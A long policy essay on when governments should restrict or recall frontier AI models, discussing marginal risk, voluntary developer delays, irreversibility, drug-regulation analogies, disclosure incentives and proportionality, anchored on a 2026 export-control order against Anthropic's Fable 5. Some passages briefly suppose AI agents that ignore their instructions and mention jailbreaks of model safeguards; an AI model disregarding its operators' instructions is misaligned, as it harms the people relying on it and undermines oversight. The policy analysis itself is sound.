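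Dario Amodei takes the same view in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wants regulation in addition to liability, and does not want compliance with AI laws to protect a company from lawsuits. This is a concession, because he heads a company that would be subject to both regulation and liability.

The premise that developers bear only part of the loss therefore holds for the worst harms. But it supports safety rules in general, including milder ones such as a duty to run certain tests. A government that wants to block a particular release also needs reason to think a milder rule would not be enough.

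### When other models give the same help

Weak safeguards on a model increase the risk of misuse only if the model gives attackers help they could not already get. If a free model provides the same help just as easily, blocking another one prevents very little misuse. This objection from marginal risk is why Anthropic's tests on weaker models were important in June. It is a good reason not to restrict a carelessly tested model that is well behind the best ones available.

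The objection applies to misuse but much less to loss of control. A criminal who already has one capable model may gain nothing from a second. But if a company deploys another AI agent that ignores its instructions, that agent can do additional damage even if many unreliable agents already exist.

Even for misuse, the objection is weak when a model is more capable than those already available, which is the case that matters most to governments. The model underlying Fable 5 appeared to be in that position in June, based on its browser exploit test. Rivals may catch up, but that only limits how long a restriction is useful.

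Small additions to risk can also accumulate. Suppose a government allows any model that gives attackers at most 10% more help than the best model already available, and that ten releases in a row each add exactly 10%. Every one of them passes, but the last gives attackers

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times as much help as the model they started with. Officials never decided that this increase was acceptable. They approved ten small steps, and each approval raised the baseline for the next. A government can avoid this by also comparing each new model with a fixed point, such as what attackers could do at the beginning of the year.

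When two developers are about to release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully tell the government that blocking its model alone would achieve nothing, because attackers would use the other one. If the government accepts both arguments, it allows a danger it could have prevented by holding back both models. It should instead ask what attackers would have if the same rule applied to every developer it can regulate. The answer includes weights that people have already downloaded, because no rule can remove them.

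The crudest version of the objection would excuse developers from protecting their models because FAR.AI found weak protection on the equally capable Grok 4.5. The least careful company would then set the standard for everyone. Governments would do better to start with the least protected models.

### Whether developers restrain themselves

If developers reliably held back dangerous models, governments would gain little by acting before release. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each voluntarily held something back.

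OpenAI gave up the most, because it abandoned a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety tests. But OpenAI was already selling that predecessor. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only about a month longer for an improved model.

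Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September but at first gave access only to vetted cybersecurity experts and the US government. On October 13 it opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Two weeks is long enough for skilled testers to find a serious flaw, but it gives defenders little time to repair the vulnerabilities that the model helps them find. Google's choice may also not have been fully independent, since it came a day after its chief executive signed an accord at the White House in which technology companies promised to police the risks of their own AI systems.

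On November 30, Amodei announced two separate delays at Anthropic. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, mistakenly described this as a delay to a model's release. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The release pause is the better evidence of restraint on outsiders' behalf, since Anthropic held models back because it judged their safeguards too weak.

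How much the training delay helps is disputed. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue, though he thought this figure slightly too low. Both may be right, because a delay can set a company back considerably against its competitors without slowing dangerous progress much. Lifland's estimate also leaves out the benefit the company hopes for, a better-protected and better-behaved model.

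These cases show that developers do sometimes give up revenue for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains why others might follow. When recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Investors did not punish Anthropic for its delays either. ABC News reported that its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though they may have risen for other reasons.

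Three announced delays are also a biased sample. Companies publicize the models they hold back, but the public has no list of those they should have held back and didn't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leader can wait more easily than a company trying to catch up.

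The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh explain why restraint can fail even when every company wants it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that each decide when to stop developing a technology for good. A more advanced technology earns more but raises the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. Suppose its rival stands still at the same level. A firm then gains by continuing as long as

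π′/π > λ

Here π is the firm's profit, π′ is how fast that profit grows as the firm advances, and λ is the rate at which disaster strikes. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where λ reaches π′/π, because each knows that its rival will stop too. If each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, each still wants both to stop but does not want to stop first. With a long enough delay, it can be rational for both to continue until disaster strikes. Distrust has a similar effect. In a simpler version of the model with a constant risk, firms that think their rival will probably never stop always race until disaster.

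Fudenberg and Koh model the danger of developing a technology, not of releasing it, so their results apply only loosely here. Still, they suggest that developers will find it easier to hold back releases than to slow training, because rivals can see whether a model is on sale but cannot easily see inside another company's data centre. The firms in the model also lose everything in a disaster. Real developers have less reason to stop if outsiders would suffer most of the harm and the company would survive.

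Earlier attempts at restraint fit this pattern. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. An article in Lawfare argues that none could be confident the others would follow. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, Bau (2026), in *Dario's weird race to the top*, praised the company but expected Wall Street and the national security establishment to press it to end the pause. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with stronger safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell how much commercial pressure influenced the timing, because the new safeguards were also a good reason to go ahead.

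Companies do hold models back voluntarily, but this restraint is fragile because the company decides when it ends, and pressure from competitors grows the longer it waits. A government has little reason to intervene while a developer is holding a model back, but it has more reason to keep the power to do so in reserve. A rule that binds every developer would also help a cautious one, because its rivals could not overtake it while it waited. Lifland, like Amodei, supports a government power to block releases, despite what he calls "many huge problems" with it, because he thinks companies are worse placed than the government to weigh the public's interests against their own.

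### Harm that nobody can undo

Acting before a release is most valuable when the release is irreversible and people will soon know more about its dangers. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in a 1974 paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which considered whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. A society that preserves the area can still develop it later, but it may never be able to undo the development. Preserving the area for now therefore has extra value, even for someone who isn't averse to risk, because the society can use what it learns in the meantime.

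An invented example shows how large this value can be. A developer is thinking of publishing a model's weights. There is a 90% chance that the model is harmless and will bring $1 billion of benefits, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous and will do $6 billion more harm than good. Publishing it now has an expected value of

0.9 × $1,000 million − 0.1 × $6,000 million = $300 million

The figure is positive, so publishing looks worthwhile. But suppose that three months of tests would reveal whether the model is dangerous, and that waiting would reduce the benefits of a harmless model by $100 million. The developer could then publish the weights only if the model turned out to be harmless:

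0.9 × ($1,000 million − $100 million) = $810 million

Waiting is worth $510 million more than publishing immediately. Even if the tests caught only half of the dangerous models, waiting would still be worth $510 million in total, well above $300 million.

Now suppose the developer offers the same model as a hosted service. It can release the model immediately, run the tests at the same time and switch the model off if they reveal a danger. If a tenth of the harm has happened by then, the expected value of releasing it now is

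0.9 × $1,000 million − 0.1 × $600 million = $840 million

Releasing the hosted model is slightly better than waiting, even though it is just as dangerous as the model with published weights, because the developer can still stop most of the harm. Waiting is better if more than 15% of the harm would happen before the developer could switch the model off. This could easily be true of a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because the attacker might need it only once.

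Waiting has this value only if somebody learns something useful in the meantime. If nobody tests the model during a three-month delay, the developer faces the same gamble afterward, and $100 million of benefits are lost if the model is harmless. A government that holds up a release to learn more should be able to name the tests it is waiting for. Some dangers appear only when people use a model, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. In such cases, a small staged release may be more informative than a longer wait.

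### The precautionary principle

People often defend restrictions by appealing to the precautionary principle instead. Under its best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Applied to AI, this modest principle means officials don't have to wait for proof that a model will cause a catastrophe, but they still have to consider what a restriction would cost.

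Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require a developer to prove that its model is safe before releasing it. Taken literally, this would keep every frontier model off the market, because no safeguards are perfect. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strong versions are also self-defeating, because regulation creates risks of its own. For example, if a restriction denies a hospital a model that would have found a flaw in its software, it exposes patients to a risk that nobody has proved acceptable either.

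Arrow and Fisher's reasoning avoids this problem because it compares the expected results of waiting and acting, and sometimes favours immediate release. It also removes the reason for waiting once the test results are in, whereas a strong precautionary rule could keep a model off the market indefinitely. But their approach needs at least rough probabilities, such as the 10% in the example, and there may be no sound way to estimate them for a new kind of danger.

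The modest principle is more useful in that situation. If officials do not know whether the chance of a catastrophe is one in ten or one in ten thousand, but a few weeks of testing could narrow the range, a short delay is a reasonable precaution. If no available test could narrow it, a delay would not help, and the government would have to decide whether to accept a danger it cannot measure.

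## The costs and errors of restriction

A government that rules on a model's release can wrongly block one that is safe enough or wrongly allow one that is not. A stricter standard allows fewer dangerous models but blocks more safe ones, and a laxer standard does the reverse, so reducing both errors requires better evidence.

Reporters may find the victims of a dangerous model and ask who approved it, but a hospital never learns that it was left exposed because officials blocked a safe model that would have repaired its software. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay on drug approval, describes people who die because a drug was blocked as buried in an "invisible graveyard". It argues that newspapers write about the victims of bad drugs but not about patients who died waiting for good ones, which makes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) too cautious.

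The imbalance is probably smaller for AI, since the victims of a cyberattack may never learn that a model was involved. It is also smaller when a government recalls a model than when it blocks one before release. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so its users knew what they had lost and complained loudly. If the government had blocked it on June 8, few people outside Anthropic would have known what they were missing.

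### What drug approval shows about delay

For half a century, economists have studied the cost of wrongly blocking or delaying drugs. American companies already had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe when, in 1962, Congress also made them prove that it worked and removed the time limit on the FDA's decision. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. Using a model based on prescription sales and spending on doctors, he estimated that about 41 a year would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole difference to it. He calculated that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, with a net loss equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. This calculation excluded the law's effects on safety.

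Other things also changed around 1962. Thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, may have made doctors and companies more cautious whatever the law required, and companies may already have found the easiest drugs. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, criticised Peltzman for ignoring such causes and used Britain, which had looser rules in the 1960s, as a comparison. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They assumed that American research would have declined at the British rate without the law, and estimated the law's separate effect:

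log(N/E) = a − 0.85D + time trends

N is the number of new drugs, E is research spending, a is a constant, and D is 0 before the law and 1 afterward. Since e^0.85 ≈ 2.3, the law more than doubled the research cost of each new drug. The law was still expensive, but it accounted for only part of the decline that Peltzman had attributed to it.

In 1992 Congress allowed drug companies to pay fees that funded faster reviews, and gave the FDA deadlines in return. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that the faster reviews saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life and lost at most about 56,000 to drugs that later proved unsafe. But a single drug may reverse this result. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx, a painkiller its maker withdrew in 2004, caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks. If 44% of the 88,000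 were fatal and each death took 16 years of life, Vioxx alone took about 620,000 years. Another FDA official disputed Graham's figures, and the agency might have approved Vioxx without the faster reviews. Still, the harm from one bad approval can outweigh the benefits of many good ones, and this is a greater worry with frontier models, whose worst possible harms are larger.

Deadlines can also make reviews worse. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 337 drugs and found that FDA approvals piled up just before deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 6.9 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety, and 3.3 times the odds of a new warning of the most serious kind. Withdrawals were rare, so the first figure is very uncertain; its standard error implies a range of about 1.5 to 32. This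 complicates the case for holds that expire automatically, because testers who are still unsure near the deadline may rush to clear a model or to find against it. A government that sets a short deadline should give its testers enough staff to meet it.

The right balance between the two errors also depends on what is at stake. The usual standard for drug approval accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated that this is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, where the best threshold was 27.9%, and too lax for prostate cancer, where it was 1.2%. By the same reasoning, officials should tolerate more doubt about a model that defenders urgently need, and less about one that could help someone start a pandemic.

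None of these numbers applies directly to AI. FDA approval took 27 months on average by the late 1960s, while the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. But a drug may be useful for decades, whereas Anthropic was already selling a successor to Fable 5 by September, so a few weeks were a noticeable part of the model's life. A bad drug mainly hurts the patients who take it, while the people a model helps and the people it endangers are often different, so a policy can be seriously unfair even when its total benefits exceed its total harms. Bioethics Today raised the same objection to adding up years of life gained and lost from faster drug reviews.

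### Defenders who lose the model

The people who protect computer networks had the most urgent complaint about the June order. Ortutay (2026), in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI*, reported that more than 100 security experts and executives, some from Adobe and Nvidia, had signed the open letter to the government. They argued that taking away the best defensive tools "without a good reason" was dangerous while America's adversaries were advancing rapidly.

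The letter also said that Anthropic's Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, and that many signatories regularly used other models for security audits. This supports their view that the release added little danger, but weakens their claim that the shutdown did great harm, since defenders could have used other models during those 18 days if they were nearly as good. If the Mythos models are much better, as Anthropic's browser test suggests, attackers would also gain more from them.

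The signatories could answer that even a modest improvement helps defenders more, because a defender has to find every serious flaw while an attacker needs only one. This is plausible for a software company that can repair what it finds, but less so for a small hospital that takes months to install updates. Repair capacity was already a concern in May, when the Office of Representative Bob Latta (2026) warned in a letter that AI was finding more flaws than existing processes could handle.

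The same letter asked the White House to expand controlled access for trusted defenders, which would meet much of the objection. Amazon's finding concerned Fable 5's safeguards, so it was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted partners for whom some of those safeguards had already been lifted. The separate suspicion about Chinese access might have justified removing particular users. Two weeks later the government allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again.

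A list is likely to include large companies and public agencies, but it may still leave out the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software. Ordinary users also lose a model they find helpful for work unrelated to security. Even a perfectly designed restriction has these drawbacks, so they count against every use of the power, though a large enough danger can outweigh them.

### Whether officials know enough

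Officials who cannot tell a routine software repair from a dangerous attack will make both errors more often. Sources told Axios that the government was struggling to keep up with the technology. In June, that struggle and personal differences led to what Axios called "a blunt instrument being hastily deployed instead of a scalpel".

A government can check a developer's claims without knowing more than the developer, and unlike the developer, it does not lose revenue if the findings are unfavourable. AISI's quick success against GPT-5.5 shows that governments can hire people with the necessary skill. Some questions also require much less skill. An official can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised more easily than whether the finished model is safe.

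The harder problem is getting decision-makers to listen to experts. The Commerce Department's testing of Fable 5 had reportedly found no significant concerns, yet the White House settled on the controls within a day of Amazon's warning. The order also covered foreign testers. Read literally, it required Anthropic to get a licence before letting AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, use the model again.

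Secrecy makes official mistakes harder to correct. In a June 26 letter, Senator Ted Budd raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings about frontier models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). In September, a coalition letter called for the release of the White House's testing framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Its signatories included Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation. Officials have good reason to withhold the details of a working attack, but not the standard a developer has to meet.

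Officials' ignorance is mainly a reason not to let them act without consulting competent testers. It would be a reason to deny governments any power to restrict a release only if no government could hire such testers, or if nobody could yet measure the danger. Nobody may yet be able to measure the danger of some kinds of loss of control, in which case both the government and the developer would be guessing.

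### Favour, revenge and rivals' complaints

A government that can stop releases can use that power to reward friends and punish enemies. Anthropic had fought the Pentagon and criticised the administration's approach to AI before the June order, so many people suspected that officials had singled it out.

Like Sacks, a White House official denied to Axios that the Pentagon dispute had played any part, and said the administration had never wanted to impose the controls. One official also told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why the administration treated Anthropic differently. The later request to OpenAI fits this explanation, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

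Officials' comments about Anthropic's manner are harder to reconcile with a neutral standard. "They screwed us," one told Axios, complaining that colleagues who had wanted to give the company another chance were now having doubts. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might be an "attitude fix" that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". A developer cannot test a model against that requirement, and a company the president likes will meet it more easily.

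The evidence suggests that poor relations made officials quicker to use a severe measure and less willing to believe Anthropic's explanation, but it does not show that they invented a danger to take revenge. A better test of equal treatment is how officials deal with a friendlier company whose model is just as capable and less well protected. FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 gave them a chance to show that they would apply the same standard to SpaceXAI.

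A developer's rivals can also abuse this power. A company that gets a competitor's model withdrawn, even briefly, may win customers while spending almost nothing. Some of the companies that contacted officials before the June shutdown may have been rivals. Officials can repeat a complainant's test, give the developer a chance to respond before they do anything lasting, and penalise a company that knowingly misleads them.

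Such rules would make misuse easier to detect but would not eliminate it. One person told Axios that the June order had created a "de-facto licensing regime" in which companies would not dare to cross the White House. If so, officials may never need to abuse the power openly, because developers will try to please them in advance. This risk counts somewhat against any power to restrict releases, and most strongly against one with no published standard.

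### Punishing candour

Anthropic had warned more loudly than other developers about the dangers of its models, and David Sacks then used those warnings to argue that a jailbreak of Fable 5 must be serious. Other companies might conclude that it is safer for them to say less about their own models' dangers.

An invented example shows how strong this incentive can be. A developer finds a serious danger in its model. If it tells the government, there is a 50% chance of a restriction that costs it $400 million. If it says nothing, there is a 10% chance that someone else finds the danger, in which case it faces the same restriction and a fine of F:

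- Expected cost of disclosing: 0.5 × $400 million = $200 million
- Expected cost of concealing: 0.1 × ($400 million + F)

A company that cared only about money would not disclose the danger unless the fine were more than $1.6 billion. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would make almost no difference to its decision.

A government can discourage concealment without larger fines. If outside testers had a 50% chance of finding the danger, concealment would save the company nothing, so even a small fine would deter it. The government could also promise not to restrict a model while its developer fixes a self-reported flaw, unless the flaw is too dangerous to leave in use. If this promise cut the chance of a restriction after disclosure to 10%, the company would again have no financial reason to hide the flaw. Aviation regulators offer similar protection to pilots who report their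 own mistakes.

Developers kept disclosing incidents after June. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic disclosed its own three break-ins. This is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI's victim already knew about the attack, and outsiders can't know how many dangers companies chose not to report. A developer that fears restriction might also keep its most capable model for internal use, which a rule about releases would not cover.

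The threat of restriction can make developers less candid about risks, mostly because of how disclosure rules are designed. The problem is worst when disclosure is voluntary and officials treat an honest warning as an admission of fault. If every developer has to submit results from the same tests, the candid ones no longer stand out.

### The cost of entering the market

A review that costs the same for every company burdens small ones most. A $20 million review would cost 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, and 20% for one with sales of $100 million. A large developer can also employ lawyers and former officials, and survive a delay that would bankrupt a start-up.

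Drug regulation gives some reason to worry about the costs of restriction. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2022) presents evidence that after the government lowered barriers to the generic drug market in 2017, more companies entered and prices fell. The easier competition also gave companies less reason to invent new drugs, but Mulligan calculates that the benefits were larger.

Approval can also help a newcomer, if customers who have never heard of the company trust the regulator. Peltzman considered whether independent evaluation of drugs might raise demand enough to outweigh its cost to the companies. The sharp fall in new drugs suggests that it did not.

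The objection is weaker while restrictions cover only frontier models. A company that can afford to train one can usually afford to have it tested, and a small developer whose model is well behind the frontier would be exempt. But a fixed threshold will cover more small companies as capable models become cheaper to build. A government can avoid this by exempting models that add nothing to what attackers already have, and by paying for the tests itself. It can't make delay equally bearable for rich and poor companies, which is another reason to keep reviews short.

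### Foreign and open-weight models

A domestic restriction may only move users to models the government does not control. While Fable 5 was offline, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reported the argument that the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) was filling the gap with GLM-5.2. The open letter said Chinese models were "only months behind" the best American ones, and that China's government probably had access to private capabilities beyond those. AISI's tests of DeepSeek's V4-Pro support the "months behind" estimate for publicly available models, at least on narrow cyber tasks.

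Drug companies responded similarly to stricter American rules. After 1962, according to Grabowski and colleagues, a steadily rising share of drugs discovered in the United States went on sale in Britain first, or only there. Customers can adapt too. Mulligan finds that people waiting for approved treatments make heavy use of potentially unsafe ones outside the FDA's control. An engineer who loses access to a hosted model may likewise download an open-weight one, which has no external filters and keeps no records that would help detect misuse. The restriction could make that engineer's work less safe.

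When a developer leads its rivals by several months, restricting its model's release gives defenders time to make repairs. Users who switch to a rival get a weaker model, so many will wait. The developer can continue its research during the restriction, and its government can still use the model. But the developer loses revenue that would have paid for its next model, so repeated or lengthy restrictions could eventually narrow its lead.

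Allies object to the June controls because they applied to users in friendly countries as well as hostile ones. Axios reported that Anthropic was already blocking access from the hostile ones. An ally whose banks and hospitals depended on Fable 5 would have lost it in one evening over a dispute in which it had no say. That gives other governments a reason to prefer models the United States cannot switch off, including Chinese ones with downloadable weights. The United States could reduce this damage by consulting allies and letting their trusted organisations keep access during a dispute.

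No such arrangement would stop foreign developers from releasing their own models. The objection therefore applies to any national power to restrict releases, but it is weaker the further a model is ahead of its foreign rivals.

### What happens without a dedicated power

Even honest, expert officials would delay useful models somewhat and lose some users to foreign ones, but better rules could greatly reduce the harm from ignorance, favouritism, lost candour and barriers to entry. Opponents of a new power may reply that governments seldom write or follow such rules, and the June order is some evidence for this.

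But the June order is also a poor argument against creating a dedicated power to restrict the release of AI models. The lack of such a law in the United States did not protect Anthropic, because officials instead used export controls, which had no published safety standard and required no interagency review.

One danger of a dedicated power is that officials would use it more often than they would issue improvised orders. An improvised order attracts attention and embarrasses the government if it goes wrong, while a routine procedure can delay dozens of models without anyone noticing. Better rules might make each decision more accurate and still increase the total number of safe models that officials block. This will depend largely on how much officials must prove before using the power and how easily they can choose a milder measure.

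## Proportionality and the choice of measure

A government with good reason to act against a frontier model still has to decide how far to go. It could demand the developer's test records, delay the model's release for two weeks or ban it. Courts in Europe and many other places judge such choices by proportionality, the requirement that a restriction serve a proper aim, help achieve it, go no further than needed and do more good than harm.

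### The four-part test

Proportionality began in German law. *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism* (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008) traces its spread across Europe and to Canada, South Africa, New Zealand and Israel, and describes the United States as a partial exception. American courts apply a similar test, strict scrutiny, only to some kinds of government action. The four-part test can help judge whether the June order was reasonable, but it is therefore a poor guide to how an American court would rule.

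In 2013 Lord Reed, a judge on the UK Supreme Court, set out a version that the whole court approved. As UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) explains, a court has to determine:

1. whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right (proper aim);
2. whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim (suitability);
3. whether the government could have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim (necessity);
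4. whether the harm to the people affected outweighs what the measure contributes to the aim (fair balance).

Suitability is easy to satisfy, because the measure only has to further the aim to some extent, but necessity is harder. According to Stone Sweet and Mathews, a measure that fails either test is disproportionate, and the court does not go on to the balancing stage.

A measure considered on its own passes a simple cost-benefit test if its total gains exceed its total losses. Closing a whole motorway to repair one lane would pass if the repair was valuable enough. The necessity test would require closing only the lane, if workers could repair it safely that way. A fuller cost-benefit analysis would compare both options and also support closing only the lane, but it would still count $100 million lost by one company the same as a dollar lost by each of 100 million people. A court applying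 the fair-balance test considers how severe the loss is for those who bear it.

The UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013) applied the test to a national-security order against a single company. In 2009 the Treasury had told everyone in the financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The bank had served two organisations involved in Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, but according to a post on the UK Human Rights Blog (2013), it did so unknowingly and despite conscientiously running procedures meant to prevent this. The court struck the order down by five votes to four. The majority held that comparable banks posed the same risk and that the Treasury had not justified singling out this one.

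A developer whose safeguards fail despite real care can make the same argument if its rivals' safeguards fail in the same way. But the four dissenting judges thought the order was proportionate, because they gave ministers more leeway on national security. The test therefore does not settle hard cases by itself. It is useful mainly because it requires a government to state its aim and explain why a milder measure would not have worked.

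Lord Reed also warned against applying the necessity test too strictly. He quoted the American judge Harry Blackmun, who observed that an imaginative judge can nearly always think of something a little less drastic. An alternative should therefore count against a restriction only if officials could have used it at the time and it would have protected people nearly as well.

### From a request for information to a ban

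The European Union's AI Act lets officials request documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and request measures from the developers, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5*. The last power, set out in the European Commission's *Article 93*, allows the Commission to ask a developer to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The article requires a "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk. For a recall, it requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate", although the EU's treaty separately requires proportionality.

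The mildest measure is a request for information. It can fix a failure to disclose, because a developer that ran good tests but kept the results private can produce them within days. If the developer never ran the tests, officials will learn that too. A request does not protect anyone in the meantime, so it is enough by itself only when the suspected danger is small or the model has not yet been released.

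Requiring further tests is appropriate when a developer skipped a test or relied on results from an earlier version of the model. The tests show whether other measures are needed, though they don't make the model safer. The developer can often run them while the model stays on sale.

When testers have found a specific weakness, the remedy is an added safeguard, such as Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5, or closer monitoring. The filter also blocks some harmless programming requests, and it may continue to do so long after a shutdown would have ended. The drawbacks of such measures are easy to overlook because the model remains available.

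A staged release is useful when a developer has tested its model reasonably well but has little evidence of how the safeguards will hold up in real use. The developer can find failures by closely watching a small group of customers, and defenders can start making repairs before attackers get the model. A staged release is less useful against loss of control, because an approved customer's AI agent can also ignore its instructions.

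A fixed delay cures haste, because it gives the developer time to finish its tests, or outsiders time to run their own.

A recall is appropriate when a serious danger becomes known after release and the developer cannot control it while the model is still in use. A government can also use a recall when a developer refuses to fix such a danger.

An indefinite ban makes sense only for a danger that no known safeguard can control. Unlike the milder measures, it does not cure carelessness. A careless developer can run the missing tests or repair its safeguards, and the reason for the ban then disappears. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) similarly states that a total ban on a hazardous product is not always proportionate but is sometimes the only possible response.

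### Delay versus recall

The Miami Herald pointed out that export controls normally govern future sales. The June order applied to a model already in use, so it looked more like a product recall. Unlike a delayed release, a recall can break what users have already built with the model. A company that has moved its software to the new model has to switch back without warning, then switch again when the recall ends.

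A recall therefore usually harms users more than a delay of the same length. The difference is smaller if they have a good substitute. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available throughout the June shutdown, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted. Officials can also reduce the disruption by giving users a few days' notice, unless the danger is too urgent.

Governments should not automatically prefer delays, because delaying every model can deprive users of more access than recalling the unsafe ones. Suppose one model in 20 is unsafe and nobody can tell which before release. Delaying all 20 by two weeks would deprive users of 280 days of access in total, while recalling the unsafe one for 18 days would deprive them of 18. But the recall would come after some people had used the unsafe model. Recall is the better policy only if officials would notice the danger quickly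 and little harm would happen before they did. Governments cannot use recall for models with downloadable weights.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a model has a serious weakness in its safeguards, and a government is choosing between two measures. An 18-day full shutdown would cost $20 million a day and cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. A 14-day staged release would cost $5 million a day and cut the chance by 0.4 points. All the figures are invented. The net benefit of either measure is

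r × L − C

where r is the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, L is the harm it would do and C is the total cost of the measure.

| | Full shutdown | Staged release |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $360 million | $70 million |
| Cut in the chance of catastrophe | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Net benefit if the harm is $10 billion | −$310 million | −$30 million |
| Net benefit if the harm is $100 billion | $140 million | $330 million |
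| Harm at which the measure breaks even | $72 billion | $17.5 billion |

Neither measure is worth its cost if the catastrophe would do $10 billion of harm, but both are if it would do $100 billion. In the second case, an official who considered only the shutdown would approve it. But the shutdown fails the necessity test, because the staged release provides four-fifths of the protection for less than a fifth of the cost.

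A supporter of the shutdown could reply that the staged release is not a true alternative, since it leaves people exposed to an extra 0.1 points of risk. Whether that compromises the aim unacceptably depends on the size of the harm. Removing the extra risk would cost $290 million, which is worth paying only if

0.1% × L > $290 million

or, in other words, if the harm would be more than $290 billion. Below that, the staged release is the better choice as long as the harm is at least $17.5 billion. Above it, the shutdown is better, and the milder measure no longer counts against it.

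Officials will rarely know how large the harm would be. Suppose they think a catastrophe would probably cost $10 billion but has a 10% chance of costing $1 trillion. The average is

0.9 × $10 billion + 0.1 × $1,000 billion = $109 billion

Officials should therefore choose the staged release, even though doing nothing would be the best choice based on the most likely figure alone. If the chance of the trillion-dollar harm were only 1%, the average would be about $20 billion and the staged release would barely be worth its cost. At 30%, the average would be $307 billion and the shutdown would be slightly better. The right measure thus depends on the probability of the worst outcome, which officials know least about.

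Officials may also be wrong about how well each measure works. If a catastrophe would cause $100 billion in harm, the staged release is better than the shutdown only if it cuts the chance of a catastrophe by more than 0.21 percentage points. It might not if attackers could easily steal an approved customer's password. Officials can test directly how well the developer controls access, but they have no comparable way to measure the probability of a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

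A measure that sounds mild is not always the cheapest. An added filter that costs users $1 million a day by blocking legitimate work would cost them $365 million over a year, slightly more than the 18-day shutdown. A government should therefore compare what each measure would cost over its whole life.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, the government used a milder measure against OpenAI, asking it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. According to Stan, the request came out of conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff on June 24 that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period".

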